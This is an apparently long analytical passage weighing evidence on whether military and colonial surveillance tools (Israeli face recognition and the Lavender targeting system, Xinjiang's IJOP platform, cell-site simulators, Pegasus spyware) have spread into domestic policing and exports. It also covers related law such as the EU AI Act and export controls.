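The army would not discuss its capabilities, but said that it tried to limit the harm to Palestinians' daily lives. *Amnesty's War on Israel Joins Its War on Technology*, by NGO Monitor, an Israeli group that criticises human rights organisations, argues that Amnesty ignores terrorism and that better technology allows less intrusive security. Palestinians did carry out stabbing attacks on soldiers and settlers in 2015. But the army added barriers and permanent staff to the main checkpoint, Checkpoint 56, in 2019, whereas checkpoints should have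 become easier to cross if scanning had replaced more intrusive measures. Two activists recalled that uninterested soldiers used to be more lenient.

Amnesty's account is also incomplete, because the organization chose not to approach Israeli officials during its research and wrote to the government only about two weeks before publication. It therefore could not compare what soldiers did with their orders.

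### Wrongful detentions in Gaza

The army's face recognition programme in Gaza grew out of the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Officials told Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that also stored Palestinians' phone calls, to draw up a "hit list" of the attackers. The unit went through footage of the attacks and brought in Corsight, a company in Tel Aviv, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza*, which relays a New York Times investigation. As the ground war spread, soldiers photographed displaced Palestinians at checkpoints and compared their faces with military records.

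Officers also used Google Photos, a free service for storing family pictures. PetaPixel's *Israel’s Vast Facial Recognition Program in Gaza Exposed* (2024) explains that they uploaded photographs of known people and searched for the same faces in other images. Google told The Intercept (2024) that the product only groups similar faces and "does not provide identities for unknown people". Grouping does not identify a stranger, but once an officer has labelled one picture of a man, grouping a new picture with it identifies him.

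An officer admitted that the programme had wrongly linked some people to Hamas. The best-known detainee is the poet Mosab Abu Toha. Soldiers pulled him aside at a checkpoint as his family tried to reach Egypt. He says, according to Engadget's *Israel’s military reportedly used Google Photos to identify civilians in Gaza*, that they blindfolded, beat and interrogated him over two days, then called it a "mistake".

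The software probably identified Abu Toha correctly. He says the soldiers knew his full name before he spoke, and the army says it questioned him because of intelligence about contacts between civilians and armed groups. The mistake was apparently in what the army believed about him, so a stricter match threshold would not have helped.

### The photographs on Amazon's servers

On 16 November 2026 the Guardian reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. The department responsible, called Rolling Stone, told Amazon in early 2024 that it wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, the company's image recognition service, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. The department's database, also called Rolling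 Stone, holds identity-card photographs and records of family ties, work permits and checkpoint crossings for millions of people, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Guardian* (2026).

*Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a BriefTea news digest that credits Haaretz, says it is unclear whether the system ever became operational. The Guardian's reporters could not establish whether the upload included photographs from Gaza's checkpoints. They did not publish the documents, as ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026) points out. The documents don't show what match threshold the army used, whether people checked the results, or whether Rekognition led to any arrest, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*.

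Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its servers, and the army declined to comment. An army colonel had earlier confirmed publicly that the military used commercial cloud storage, according to Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*.

News outlets differ on how the army had used Rekognition. The Jerusalem Post writes that the army reportedly used it early in the war to identify hostages and suspected terrorists. Truzman (2026), in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*, a critique for the pro-Israel media monitor HonestReporting, says that the Guardian linked Rekognition only to identifying hostages and did not name the software used on suspects. He adds that the known misidentifications in Gaza involved Corsight's programme.

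His narrower reading is safer, and there is separate evidence for the search for victims. In October 2023 civilians led by a former deputy head of Israel's cyber agency used Rekognition to look for missing and dead people. They then handed the project to the army because the data was too sensitive to keep, Biometric Update reported. The army therefore had some experience with the service before it uploaded the 3.5 million photographs. That makes it more likely that the army at least tried Rekognition on them, but doesn't show that soldiers ever relied on the results.

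Truzman also notes that Amazon recommends a similarity threshold of 99% or higher for public safety, with people checking the matches. The similarity score measures how alike two faces appear to the software, not how often its matches are correct, and even a very low rate of false matches can produce many of them in a search of 3.5 million photographs.

### Lavender

Lavender is a targeting system that reportedly ranked people, whereas Rekognition and Corsight's software identify them. In April 2024, the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as potential targets for air strikes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*.

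Six Israeli intelligence officers described how the targeting software worked. Engineers gave it data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it learned which features they tended to share, such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Commanders chose the score at which a person became a target for bombing, and lowering it produced more targets. Los Angeles's Operation LASER also ranked people by points, but police officials wrote its rules by hand, and a high score led to more police attention.

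According to the officers, a sample check found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 people, it wrongly marked about 3,700. Some officers said they spent around 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. Commanders reportedly accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking militant. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked men to their family homes, where strikes often killed other people.

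The army denied this. It said it had no AI system that identified terrorists or predicted who was one, that Lavender was just a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The last claim is compatible with the officers' account, because an army can require a careful check and officers under pressure can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The claim about prediction is harder to believe, because in 2023 a senior Unit 8200 officer gave a talk at Tel Aviv University about using machine learning to find unknown members of Hamas. He described ranking people by how closely they resembled known members and setting a threshold, though he also said humans made the decisions.

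Lavender, which has no known police customer, was one of several digital tools that the army used in Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes another that used phone locations to monitor the evacuation of the north. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a legal analysis, argues that Lavender and face recognition have eroded the protection of civilians.

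### Cameras and number plates inside Israel

Whether Mabat 2000 counts as domestic policing depends on the disputed status of East Jerusalem. The Israel Police run the system under Israeli law because Israel annexed the area. Most other governments consider East Jerusalem occupied, and on that view the police are controlling an occupied population. Mabat 2000 dates from around 2000, so it can't have come from the army's Wolf systems. The authorities have been improving its face recognition since 2017.

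Amnesty International surveyed ten square kilometres of East Jerusalem and found one or two cameras every five metres. It couldn't identify who made the face recognition software. Some of the cameras came from Hikvision, a Chinese company, and TKH Security, a Dutch one.

Police within Israel's recognised borders provide a clearer test. They use a network of number-plate cameras called Hawk-Eye to look up where a car has been. They ran it for years without a specific law, until the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed one in 2024. In September 2023, ministers backed a bill to allow police face recognition cameras in public places, citing a wave of killings in Arab towns. This fits Julian Go's argument that police adopt tougher methods when they see a minority as a threat.

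But neither the network nor the bill proves that anything moved from the West Bank. Wolf Pack stores number plates too, but police in many countries have plate readers, so Hawk-Eye looks more like parallel development. The police and the army both used Corsight's software to identify victims of the Hamas attacks in October 2023, but they used it at the same time. The Hebron cameras have a documented military origin, since the army says it adapted parts of the system from Gaza, but that moved the technology from one occupied population to another. A police search of Wolf Pack in an ordinary criminal case, or a contract for the same software, would be evidence that the technology had moved into Israel itself.

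### Corsight in Essex

Corsight's best-documented foreign police customer is Essex Police, in south-east England. In 2024 the force began using the company's software to scan passers-by from vans, less than a year after Corsight began working for Israeli military intelligence in Gaza. No public document compares the software used in Essex with the version used in Gaza, so it is unclear whether they are the same product.

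The force's assessment of the software relied on the supplier's claim that it had the lowest bias of any algorithm that NIST, the US standards institute, had tested. Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, reported in 2025 that NIST's published results did not support the claim.

University of Cambridge researchers later tested the system on the street with 188 volunteers. It recognised about half of those on the watchlist, and false matches were very rare. But it recognised Black people significantly more often than others, and men more often than women. Essex Police paused its deployments and worked with the supplier on an update. The force said a second study had found no significant bias.

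In Essex, a wanted person who walked past the van was more likely to be caught if they were Black, but nobody was wrongly identified as a result of this bias. With Britain's national photograph database, by contrast, the software more often mistook innocent Black people for someone else.

The evidence about Oosto, another Israeli face recognition company, is weaker. The company was called AnyVision when the army reportedly installed face scanners at crossings where Palestinians enter Israel. Microsoft withdrew its investment in 2020, although it couldn't substantiate claims that AnyVision's technology was being used unethically, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. Oosto's known customers are mostly businesses such as casinos and shops, and none of its sales to police is as well documented as Corsight's in Essex.

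### Rekognition went to American police first

Amazon launched Rekognition in 2016, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was using it by the following year. Police in Orlando, Florida, tested it too. In 2018 the ACLU used it to compare the members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and it falsely matched 28 of the 535 members. The ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, and Amazon replied that police should set it much higher.

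In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for a year, and it later extended the suspension indefinitely. The policy did not cover armies, and in early 2024 the Israeli military was preparing to use the service.

This order of events counts against a boomerang, but it doesn't prove that influence ran the other way. Nothing suggests that Israeli officers learned from a sheriff in Oregon. Both organisations got the same tool from a civilian supplier, which is parallel development. Google Photos, which anyone can use for free, is an even clearer example.

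### What "battle-tested" is worth

Companies and their critics both say that surveillance tools have been tested in battle or under occupation. Mondoweiss' *How the machine tested on Palestinians* (2026), an opinion article, claims that the machinery now used against immigrants in America was "built and tested on us". But its subheading gives a different origin, saying that the tools were originally developed to target Muslims after the attacks of September 2001.

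The article's example of an Israeli arms company's surveillance systems on the Mexican border is better supported. In 2014 U.S. Customs and Border Protection gave Elbit Systems a contract for camera and radar towers in Arizona. Elbit had already supplied sensors for the barrier that Israel built in and around the West Bank, and the agency wanted existing technology because an earlier attempt to develop its own had failed. Elbit's record under occupation could well have helped it win the contract, but towers used along a peaceful border could also have met the agency's requirement for existing technology.

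Essex Police provide little support for the claim that the "battle-tested" label helps sell face recognition, because their assessment relied on a civilian laboratory's results. It would be odd for a careful buyer to rely on the technology's use in Gaza instead, because the army has published no error rates, people it wrongly detains have no easy way to correct the record, and soldiers may never learn whether a man they released was a militant. "Battle-tested" therefore means only that an army has used a product, not that anyone knows how well it works. A tender that awarded points for military use would show that the label helps sell products.

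### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An EU country's army could therefore use a system like Blue Wolf without breaking the act, though other laws would still apply.

Police face much stricter rules. Since 2 February 2025 the act has banned them from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

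- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the country must have a law allowing it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use, within 24 hours in an emergency. A police version of Red Wolf on a public street would almost certainly be illegal, because it would scan everyone to decide who could pass.

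The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. Police will generally need approval within 48 hours, but not for a first attempt to identify a suspect from evidence directly linked to a crime. This part of the act was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it until December 2027.

The EU's AI Act excludes military uses, but if an army's software moves to a police force in the EU, even temporarily, the act covers the police use. It has no separate rules for products developed on an occupied population, so police in the EU can buy from Corsight under the same rules as from any other supplier. It also doesn't stop European companies from selling cameras to the police in Jerusalem, and it doesn't bind Essex Police, since Britain has left the EU.

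## Xinjiang's policing platform and China's surveillance exports

Police in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a database at least as ambitious as the Israeli army's Wolf Pack. It collects data on everyone in the region, and officials have used it to choose people for detention, mainly Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. By 2019, credible estimates put the number of people in "political education" camps at up to a million.

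The platform came from a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics company. In March 2016 CETC announced it had won a contract for a program that would gather data on people's everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism.

### Inside the police app

Outsiders know the platform best through the officers' phone app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. They rebuilt many of the app's screens and read its source code. Without a password, they couldn't see real records or examine the central system, so their findings show what officers had to look for but not exactly how the computers chose people.

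The platform takes in data from street cameras, checkpoints and devices that record the identifying codes of nearby phones. Officials add more on home visits, from a person's blood type to their height in centimetres, and the platform links it all to the person's national identity number. Much of it seemed to run on simple rules of the form "if A, then B":

| What sets off an alert | Where the data comes from | What the officer has to find out |
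|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the owner buys petrol for a car | Identity cards and number plates at petrol stations | Whether the driver borrowed, rented or bought the car |
| A household uses an unusual amount of electricity | Meter readings | Whether the family has new appliances, is renovating or farms |
| Someone stays abroad "too long" | Records of foreign travel | Where they went, why, and whom they know there |
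| Someone's relative gets a new phone number | Phone accounts and family records | Why the relative wanted it |

The app also listed 36 types of people for special attention. They included unofficial imams, people who had gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, and people who seldom used their front door. The app treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

### From an alert to a camp

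An alert usually led to a visit from an officer, who questioned the person or their relatives, chose an explanation from a menu, and recorded whether the police should investigate further. When the platform recognised someone at a checkpoint, officers could instead receive instructions through the app to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately. After police released him from a detention centre, a man named Alim set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall, and an officer advised him to avoid public places.

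In one week of June 2017, the platform gave officials in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 people it had flagged as suspicious, according to a leaked bulletin, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. They were temporarily unable to detain another 5,508.

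The results varied widely by prefecture. Hotan sent 75% of its flagged people to the camps, and Kizilsu sent 28%. Hotan put 542 people in criminal detention, while Kashgar, which had five times as many names to deal with, reported none. The bulletin's figures don't add up exactly in translation, but that doesn't explain differences this large. The prefectures may have had different kinds of suspects, but local officials probably also had a good deal of influence over what happened after an alert.

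An official who worked with the platform gave Human Rights Watch (2020) a similar account. Once each area had a quota for arrests, officers began to detain people at random, including drunks and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them of extremism. Later, when officers couldn't keep up with the alerts, they often asked leading questions and reported that everything was fine.

Human Rights Watch also analysed a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. One was a woman the platform had flagged for four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but did not accuse any of those people of committing or plotting violence.

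Everyone on the Aksu list appears to be Uyghur, although about a fifth of the area's residents are not. Most of the app's rules do not mention religion or ethnicity. If officials had applied the rules about petrol and electricity evenly, the list should have included roughly 400 people who are not Uyghur. Either the religious criteria mattered much more than the rest or officials ignored alerts about non-Uyghur residents.

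More advanced software would not necessarily have helped. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the platform with five other systems, including Lavender, and concludes that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determined detentions. According to the paper, the authorities have not disclosed results from the platform's pilot. But an error rate would mean little here, because the software was right about the four phone calls and a more accurate version would have flagged the same woman.

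### The government's defence

The Chinese government says it is fighting separatism, terrorism and extremism in Xinjiang. The region had suffered serious violence, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, its capital. In March 2019 the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. Its embassy in London said there had been no terrorist incident for three years, according to WHYY's *Secret documents reveal how China mass detention camps work*. The embassy also denied that Xinjiang had detention camps, said the facilities were vocational centres, and called the leaked files "pure fabrication", according to ICIJ's *China Cables* (2019).

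The files are probably genuine. An expert on classified Chinese documents told ICIJ that the files matched official templates exactly, and Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on the separate list from Aksu. The claim about terrorism is harder to check because the government controls information about violence in the region. Even if attacks did stop, that would not show that the platform had identified the attackers, because detaining hundreds of thousands of people might reduce violence however the police chose them.

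### Is Xinjiang a colony?

Whether the platform counts as domestic policing depends on Xinjiang's status, as with the cameras in East Jerusalem. The Qing dynasty conquered the region in the 1750s and made it a province in 1884. Uyghur independence groups call it East Turkestan and consider it occupied. Some scholars call it a settler colony, citing the conquest, decades of migration by China's Han majority, and Han control of the most powerful posts. The Chinese government says Xinjiang has been part of China since ancient times.

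Calling Xinjiang "occupied" is difficult to defend in law, since other governments recognise it as Chinese territory. "Colonial" is easier to defend, because a state can run part of its own recognised territory as a colony, as France did in Algeria. If Xinjiang is a colony, a tool that spreads from there to police in the rest of China has moved from colonial rule into domestic policing; otherwise, one domestic police force has copied another.

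Several parts of Xinjiang's system came from elsewhere. Beijing tested dividing neighbourhoods into small surveillance grids in 2004. Chen Quanguo, who became Xinjiang's party secretary after holding power in Tibet, brought with him the practice of building dense networks of street-corner police stations, a clear example of the personnel route. In 2003, China's police ministry also began to adopt "intelligence-led policing", which British police had developed in the 1990s.

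The best candidate for a military origin of the platform is a Chinese army doctrine about joining sensors, communications and command into a single system. Human Rights Watch says this doctrine influenced the platform. That is plausible because a defence contractor built the platform, but a manual, or a named officer who took the doctrine to the police, would be stronger evidence.

### American suppliers

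Chinese police also bought technology from the United States, long before Chinese surveillance companies became major exporters. The Associated Press (2025) concluded that American firms "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state over 25 years, and sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to its police, government and surveillance companies. The reporters had internal emails and a database from Landasoft, a Chinese company whose software was central to the detentions in Xinjiang, as well as more than 4,000 procurement bids (Associated Press, *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*).

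According to Slashdot's summary, *US Tech Companies Enabled the Surveillance and Detention of Hundreds of Thousands*, IBM began working in 2009 with the Chinese defence contractor Huadi on predictive policing for the Golden Shield, a national programme to connect police databases. The Associated Press's *Takeaways from AP's investigation* reports that during the 2010s IBM's agents in China sold its link analysis program, i2, to police forces including Xinjiang's. IBM described any such dealings as "old, stale interactions". It said it knew of no current abuse of its older systems and that any misuse was outside its control.

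The leaked emails are good evidence of the i2 sales, but the broader claim that American companies largely built the system is harder to assess. Human Rights Watch identified mostly Chinese components in the 2017 version of the police app. Baidu supplied the maps, Face++ the face matching and CETC's subsidiary the communications software. American firms may have mattered more in the earlier years, when China's police were building their databases.

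The main restrictions on these sales came after the mass detentions had begun. In August 2018 the US government put CETC on an export control list, which limited its access to American technology with military uses. In February 2019 Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American company, announced that it would stop selling DNA sequencers to Xinjiang's police.

### Selling a camera and copying a practice

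CETC has also built a system with the same name as the Xinjiang platform in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, which has China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority. A procurement document from January 2020 lists the price as about $43 million. The shared name and builder are good evidence that the product spread within China through its vendor, but Human Rights Watch could not establish how the police in Yinchuan used the system.

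A police force can buy the cameras and software that Xinjiang's police use without adopting their rules about who is suspicious, their home visits or their arrest quotas. Hikvision, a CETC subsidiary, won a contract in 2017 to supply equipment for the platform, and it also made some of the cameras in East Jerusalem. That doesn't mean Israeli police learned anything from Xinjiang. A practice can also spread without the same product. Tokson describes cameras outside Xinjiang that trigger a "Uyghur alarm" based on a person's facial features, which any supplier's software could do if trained to.

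Foreign sales raise the same problem. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, advertised its "Safe City" service in Laos in 2015, but the advertisement is little evidence of how the police used it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Such help would be closer to exporting a practice because it involves staff as well as equipment. A foreign police manual that used the Xinjiang platform's 36 types of people, for example, would be evidence of copying, but no such manual is publicly known.

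### What the trade data show

The strongest quantitative evidence on exports comes from the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. Their earlier paper *AI-tocracy* (2023) found that local political unrest in China led police to buy more face recognition technology, which helped to suppress later unrest. The companies that won the contracts gained access to government data, such as street video, that they could use to train their software. They developed more products and became more likely to export.

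In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) then examined foreign sales from 2008 to 2021. They searched company websites and news reports with software, checked the results by hand, and found 1,636 deals. In their main analysis, which covers the 100 largest economies, China had 238 export deals with 83 countries, and the United States had 211 with 57.

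China exports a lot of most things, so the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots. For other exporters, a sale to a given country was 36 percentage points less likely in surveillance AI than in the other technologies. For China it was about 12 points more likely. The difference between the two, 47 points, is the first estimate in this table:

| What the economists estimated | Percentage points | Standard error |
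|---|---|---|
| China's extra tendency to export surveillance AI | 47.4 | 3.0 |
| China's extra tendency to sell it to autocracies and weak democracies | 22.2 | 10.3 |
| The same tendency for the United States | −1.5 | 7.7 |
| Rise in the chance that an autocracy or weak democracy buys it from China in a year with much more unrest | 7.3 to 9.7 | 4.1 to 4.8 |

"Much more unrest" here means an increase of one standard deviation. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of an estimate, so China's export advantage is well established, but its bias towards less democratic buyers could be anywhere from about 2 to 42 points. The simplest estimate for unrest is compatible with no effect, and the estimates that control for trade and economic growth only just rule that out.

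The study's design makes the link between unrest and purchases of Chinese surveillance AI more convincing than the standard errors alone would. The economists compared each country with itself in other years and found that purchases rose in the year of the unrest but not in the years before or after. They found no such rise in mature democracies, in purchases of surveillance AI from the United States, or in imports of other advanced Chinese technology. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which suggests threatened governments were buying several tools of control at once.

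It is much less clear whether the technology keeps such governments in power. Elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the purchases caused this. Purchases from the United States were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain. One of the 21 heavier buyers from China later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter buyers. With so few countries, the difference could easily be due to chance.

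The data also come largely from company announcements and news reports, and American firms may be quieter about sales to autocrats. But leaving the United States out of the comparison gave similar results. Contract values are known for only about 5% of the deals. Some buyers were private companies, and a recorded deal does not show whether the police ever used the product.

The study is good evidence that Chinese companies sell surveillance technology to governments facing unrest. Its main limitation for the boomerang thesis is that it doesn't separate products that police had used in Xinjiang from those used only elsewhere in China. To show that tools from a colonial setting had spread abroad, a researcher would have to trace individual products, starting with those sold by suppliers to the platform, such as Hikvision.

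### China's export controls

The economists suggest that governments regulate this trade as they already regulate technology with both civilian and military uses. China already controls some AI exports. In August 2020 it added speech recognition and software that recommends content based on users' data to its catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. Companies need a licence to export a restricted technology, but only have to register the contract for a freely exportable one. The catalogue lists technologies, not buyers or uses, so the sale of a police platform would need a licence only if it transferred a restricted technology.

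## Phone interception tools and spyware sold to police

Sales of phone trackers to American police were hard to follow because for years police forces signed agreements not to discuss the equipment, even in court. China's surveillance exports were much easier for economists to count, partly because the sellers announced them. The trade in phone spyware, in which Israeli companies play a leading part, has been almost as secret as the sale of phone trackers.

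### How a fake mast finds a phone

A mobile phone looks for the mast with the best signal and sends the network an identifying number stored on its SIM card. A cell-site simulator imitates a mast, so nearby phones send this number to the police instead. Officers who know a suspect's number can drive around with the device and use the phone's signal to find the building it is in.

If police don't know a suspect's phone number, they can record every phone at several places where the suspect has been. Suppose there are 2,000 phones at the first place, and one in 100 of the phones belonging to other people turns up at each later place by chance. About 20 phones will still be on the list after the second place, and probably only the suspect's after the third.

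Either way, the device also contacts the phones of everyone else in range. A federal agent acknowledged this in a sworn statement about a search for an immigrant, according to The Intercept's *Feds Used Secretive Phone Tracking Tool to Hunt Down Undocumented Immigrant* (2017).

### Military trackers or police trackers?

The best-known cell-site simulator is the StingRay, made by the defence contractor Harris, now L3Harris. Defense One writes that the military needed it to track militants in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Responsible Statecraft also gives it a military origin. Soldiers used such devices in both wars, but FBI records show that the bureau was using them by 1995, six years before the invasion of Afghanistan. Harris sold to both the military and the police, so war may have improved the product, but American law enforcement was already using the basic technology before the wars.

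There is better evidence of a transfer for the "dirtbox", a version that works from aircraft. The FBI flew dirtboxes over Washington during the protests of June 2020, and the US military had long used them to track terrorist networks in the Middle East, according to Defense One. In 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had helped the US Marshals Service, which hunts fugitives, develop its airborne trackers, and in 2004 had arranged for it to receive over $1 million worth of equipment. This was a transfer from an intelligence agency to a police agency, although the Marshals took part in developing the trackers.

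By 2018 the ACLU had identified 75 agencies in 27 states and Washington, D.C., that owned cell-site simulators. Many local forces had bought theirs with federal counter-terrorism grants.

### Cases dropped to protect a secret

The Federal Communications Commission allowed Harris to sell its cell-site simulators to local police on condition that the police coordinated with the FBI first. The FBI then had police agencies sign secrecy agreements. One, with the sheriff of Erie County, New York, let the FBI ask for a criminal case to be dropped if going ahead would reveal how the device worked. The FBI argued that criminals and terrorists who knew the details could avoid detection. In 2015 it said the agreements did not stop officers from telling a court they had used a simulator, but many officers had acted as though the agreements did.

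In Tallahassee, Florida, Tadrae McKenzie faced at least four years in prison for robbing a marijuana dealer with a BB gun. His lawyers suspected that police had found him with a cell-site simulator, and a judge ordered officers to show them the device. Prosecutors then offered McKenzie six months' probation, which is hard to explain except as a way to avoid showing it. Prosecutors in St Louis dropped more than a dozen charges against three people accused of robbery shortly before an officer was due to answer questions about a StingRay, a brand of simulator. They denied any connection, and nothing public disproves this.

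A Baltimore detective testified in 2015 that his department had used cell-site simulators about 4,300 times since 2007, an average of more than once a day. In 2014, prosecutors withdrew evidence after a judge threatened to hold another detective in contempt for refusing to explain how police had found a phone. Secrecy agreements hid the method from the judges and voters who, in Coyne and Hall's theory, might have blocked it.

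### Warrants and the inspector general

Before 2015, police often used cell-site simulators under a pen-register order, which a judge grants if officers certify that the information is relevant to an investigation. The law behind these orders was written for devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. In September 2015 the Justice Department told its agents to also get a search warrant, which requires probable cause. DHS adopted a similar policy the next month. Both policies made exceptions for emergencies, and neither covered local police working alone.

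A department can withdraw its own policy, so it matters whether the Constitution also requires a warrant. Appeals courts in Maryland and the District of Columbia ruled in 2016 and 2017 that it generally does. But no federal circuit court had decided the question, according to Brookings' *ICE acquisition of surveillance technologies accelerates the loss of public trust*. One circuit court avoided the question in 2016, noting that the Justice Department had never conceded that it needed a warrant. *Carpenter* points towards requiring a warrant, although that case concerned records from phone companies.

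In February 2023 the DHS inspector general reported that the Secret Service and ICE's investigative branch, Homeland Security Investigations, had broken the law when tracking phones in 2020 and 2021. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2023), federal agents need both a warrant and a pen-register order, and they had not always obtained the order. HSToday reported that they had obtained the required warrants in the cases the auditors reviewed. The failures to obtain orders occurred in emergencies. ICE had also broken privacy rules.

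ICE used simulators against crime before it used them for deportation. The 2017 case in The Intercept was the first immigration arrest of this kind known to Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer who had studied the devices. BET's *ICE Bought Vehicles Capable of Tracking Cellphones* reports that ICE paid $825,000 in May 2025 for vehicles fitted with simulators. YAC News' *ICE seeks 1,500 intelligence analysts for AI surveillance and biometric tracking* (2026) describes the devices as in daily use.

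### From Unit 8200 to private spyware

A cell-site simulator can show police where a phone is, but not what its owner wrote in an encrypted app. An ordinary wiretap doesn't help much either, because the messages are scrambled as they cross the network. Spyware takes over the phone itself, where the messages are readable. The most advanced kinds can do this without the owner clicking on anything, then copy photographs and messages or switch on the microphone.

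Much of the expertise came from Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. It trains conscripts in their late teens, and many leave for technology companies a few years later. Their work in the unit includes surveillance of Palestinians under occupation. In 2014, 43 veterans and reservists refused to take part in operations against Palestinians. They said the unit collected private information about people with no connection to violence, which could be used to pressure them into becoming informers.

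The New York Times reported in 2022 that nearly all the researchers at NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, had served in intelligence, many of them in Unit 8200. Ehud Schneorson, a former commander of the unit, founded NSO's rival Paragon Solutions with partners including Ehud Barak, a former prime minister.

These careers are good evidence that skills moved from military intelligence to companies that sell to police, but they don't show that the army's code moved too. NSO built Pegasus to sell, and Mexico was a customer by 2011. In 2021, the human rights group Front Line Defenders found Pegasus on the phones of six Palestinian activists. Nobody has proved that Israeli intelligence put it there, but if it did, a commercial product had moved from the export market to the occupation.

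### What an Israeli export licence controls

Israel's export controls, unlike China's, depend on the buyer. Under a 2007 law, a company needs one licence from the Defence Ministry to market spyware to a foreign customer and another to deliver it. In late 2021, after journalists had exposed many abuses of Pegasus, the ministry cut the list of countries where companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37, according to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. The ministry also required buyers to promise to use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime.

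But the ministry that grants the licences also has an interest in arms sales and good relations with buyers, and the New York Times found that Israel had used approval of Pegasus sales as a diplomatic reward. Promises about how the software will be used are also hard to check once the customer has it.

Other suppliers also limit what Israel can achieve alone. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) traced the connections between 435 manufacturers, investors, individuals and other entities in the spyware market, across 42 countries. British officials estimated in 2026 that about 100 countries had access to spyware and similar tools, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026).

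The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021 for supplying governments that had targeted journalists, activists and officials. Yet the FBI had tested Pegasus in late 2020 and early 2021. NSO still wants American customers and has spent close to $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020. In October 2025 a US judge barred it from targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the punitive damages against it from $167 million to $4 million, as Kovacs reported in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (2025). NSO has appealed.

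### Pegasus and the Israeli police

Export licences don't apply to sales inside Israel. In January 2022 Calcalist reported that the Israel Police had used Pegasus for years, sometimes without a court order, against targets that included leaders of protests against Benjamin Netanyahu while he was prime minister. The next month it named 26 people whose phones it said police had hacked, including senior civil servants and Netanyahu's son. It also reported that the police had bought the software in 2013 and used it much more under Roni Alsheikh, who became commissioner in 2015 after serving as deputy head of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service.

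An official inquiry led by Deputy Attorney General Amit Merari reported that August. It rejected Calcalist's most serious claim, finding no evidence that police had hacked phones without a court order. But it found that the software had collected kinds of information that the wiretap orders did not allow. Israel's wiretapping law dates from 1979, when a judge could authorise police to listen to a line from a certain day onwards. Spyware can also copy years of old messages, notes and contacts, so a judge who approves a wiretap may allow far more than she intended unless somebody restricts the software.

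The police's use of Pegasus is a fairly strong case of intelligence methods entering domestic policing. NSO, whose staff got much of their training in the military, supplied the spyware, and Alsheikh had worked in a security service that relies heavily on surveillance. His career doesn't prove that he brought the idea to the police, since they had bought Pegasus two years before he arrived.

### The Shin Bet's phone records and Covid

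Israel also gave its security service, the Shin Bet, the power to collect phone records from the country's telephone companies for counter-terrorism, and the agency began doing so in 2002. The records showed who called whom and where each phone was, but not what people said. The public learned of the database, known as "the Tool", in March 2020, when the government used it on ordinary patients to trace Covid infections.

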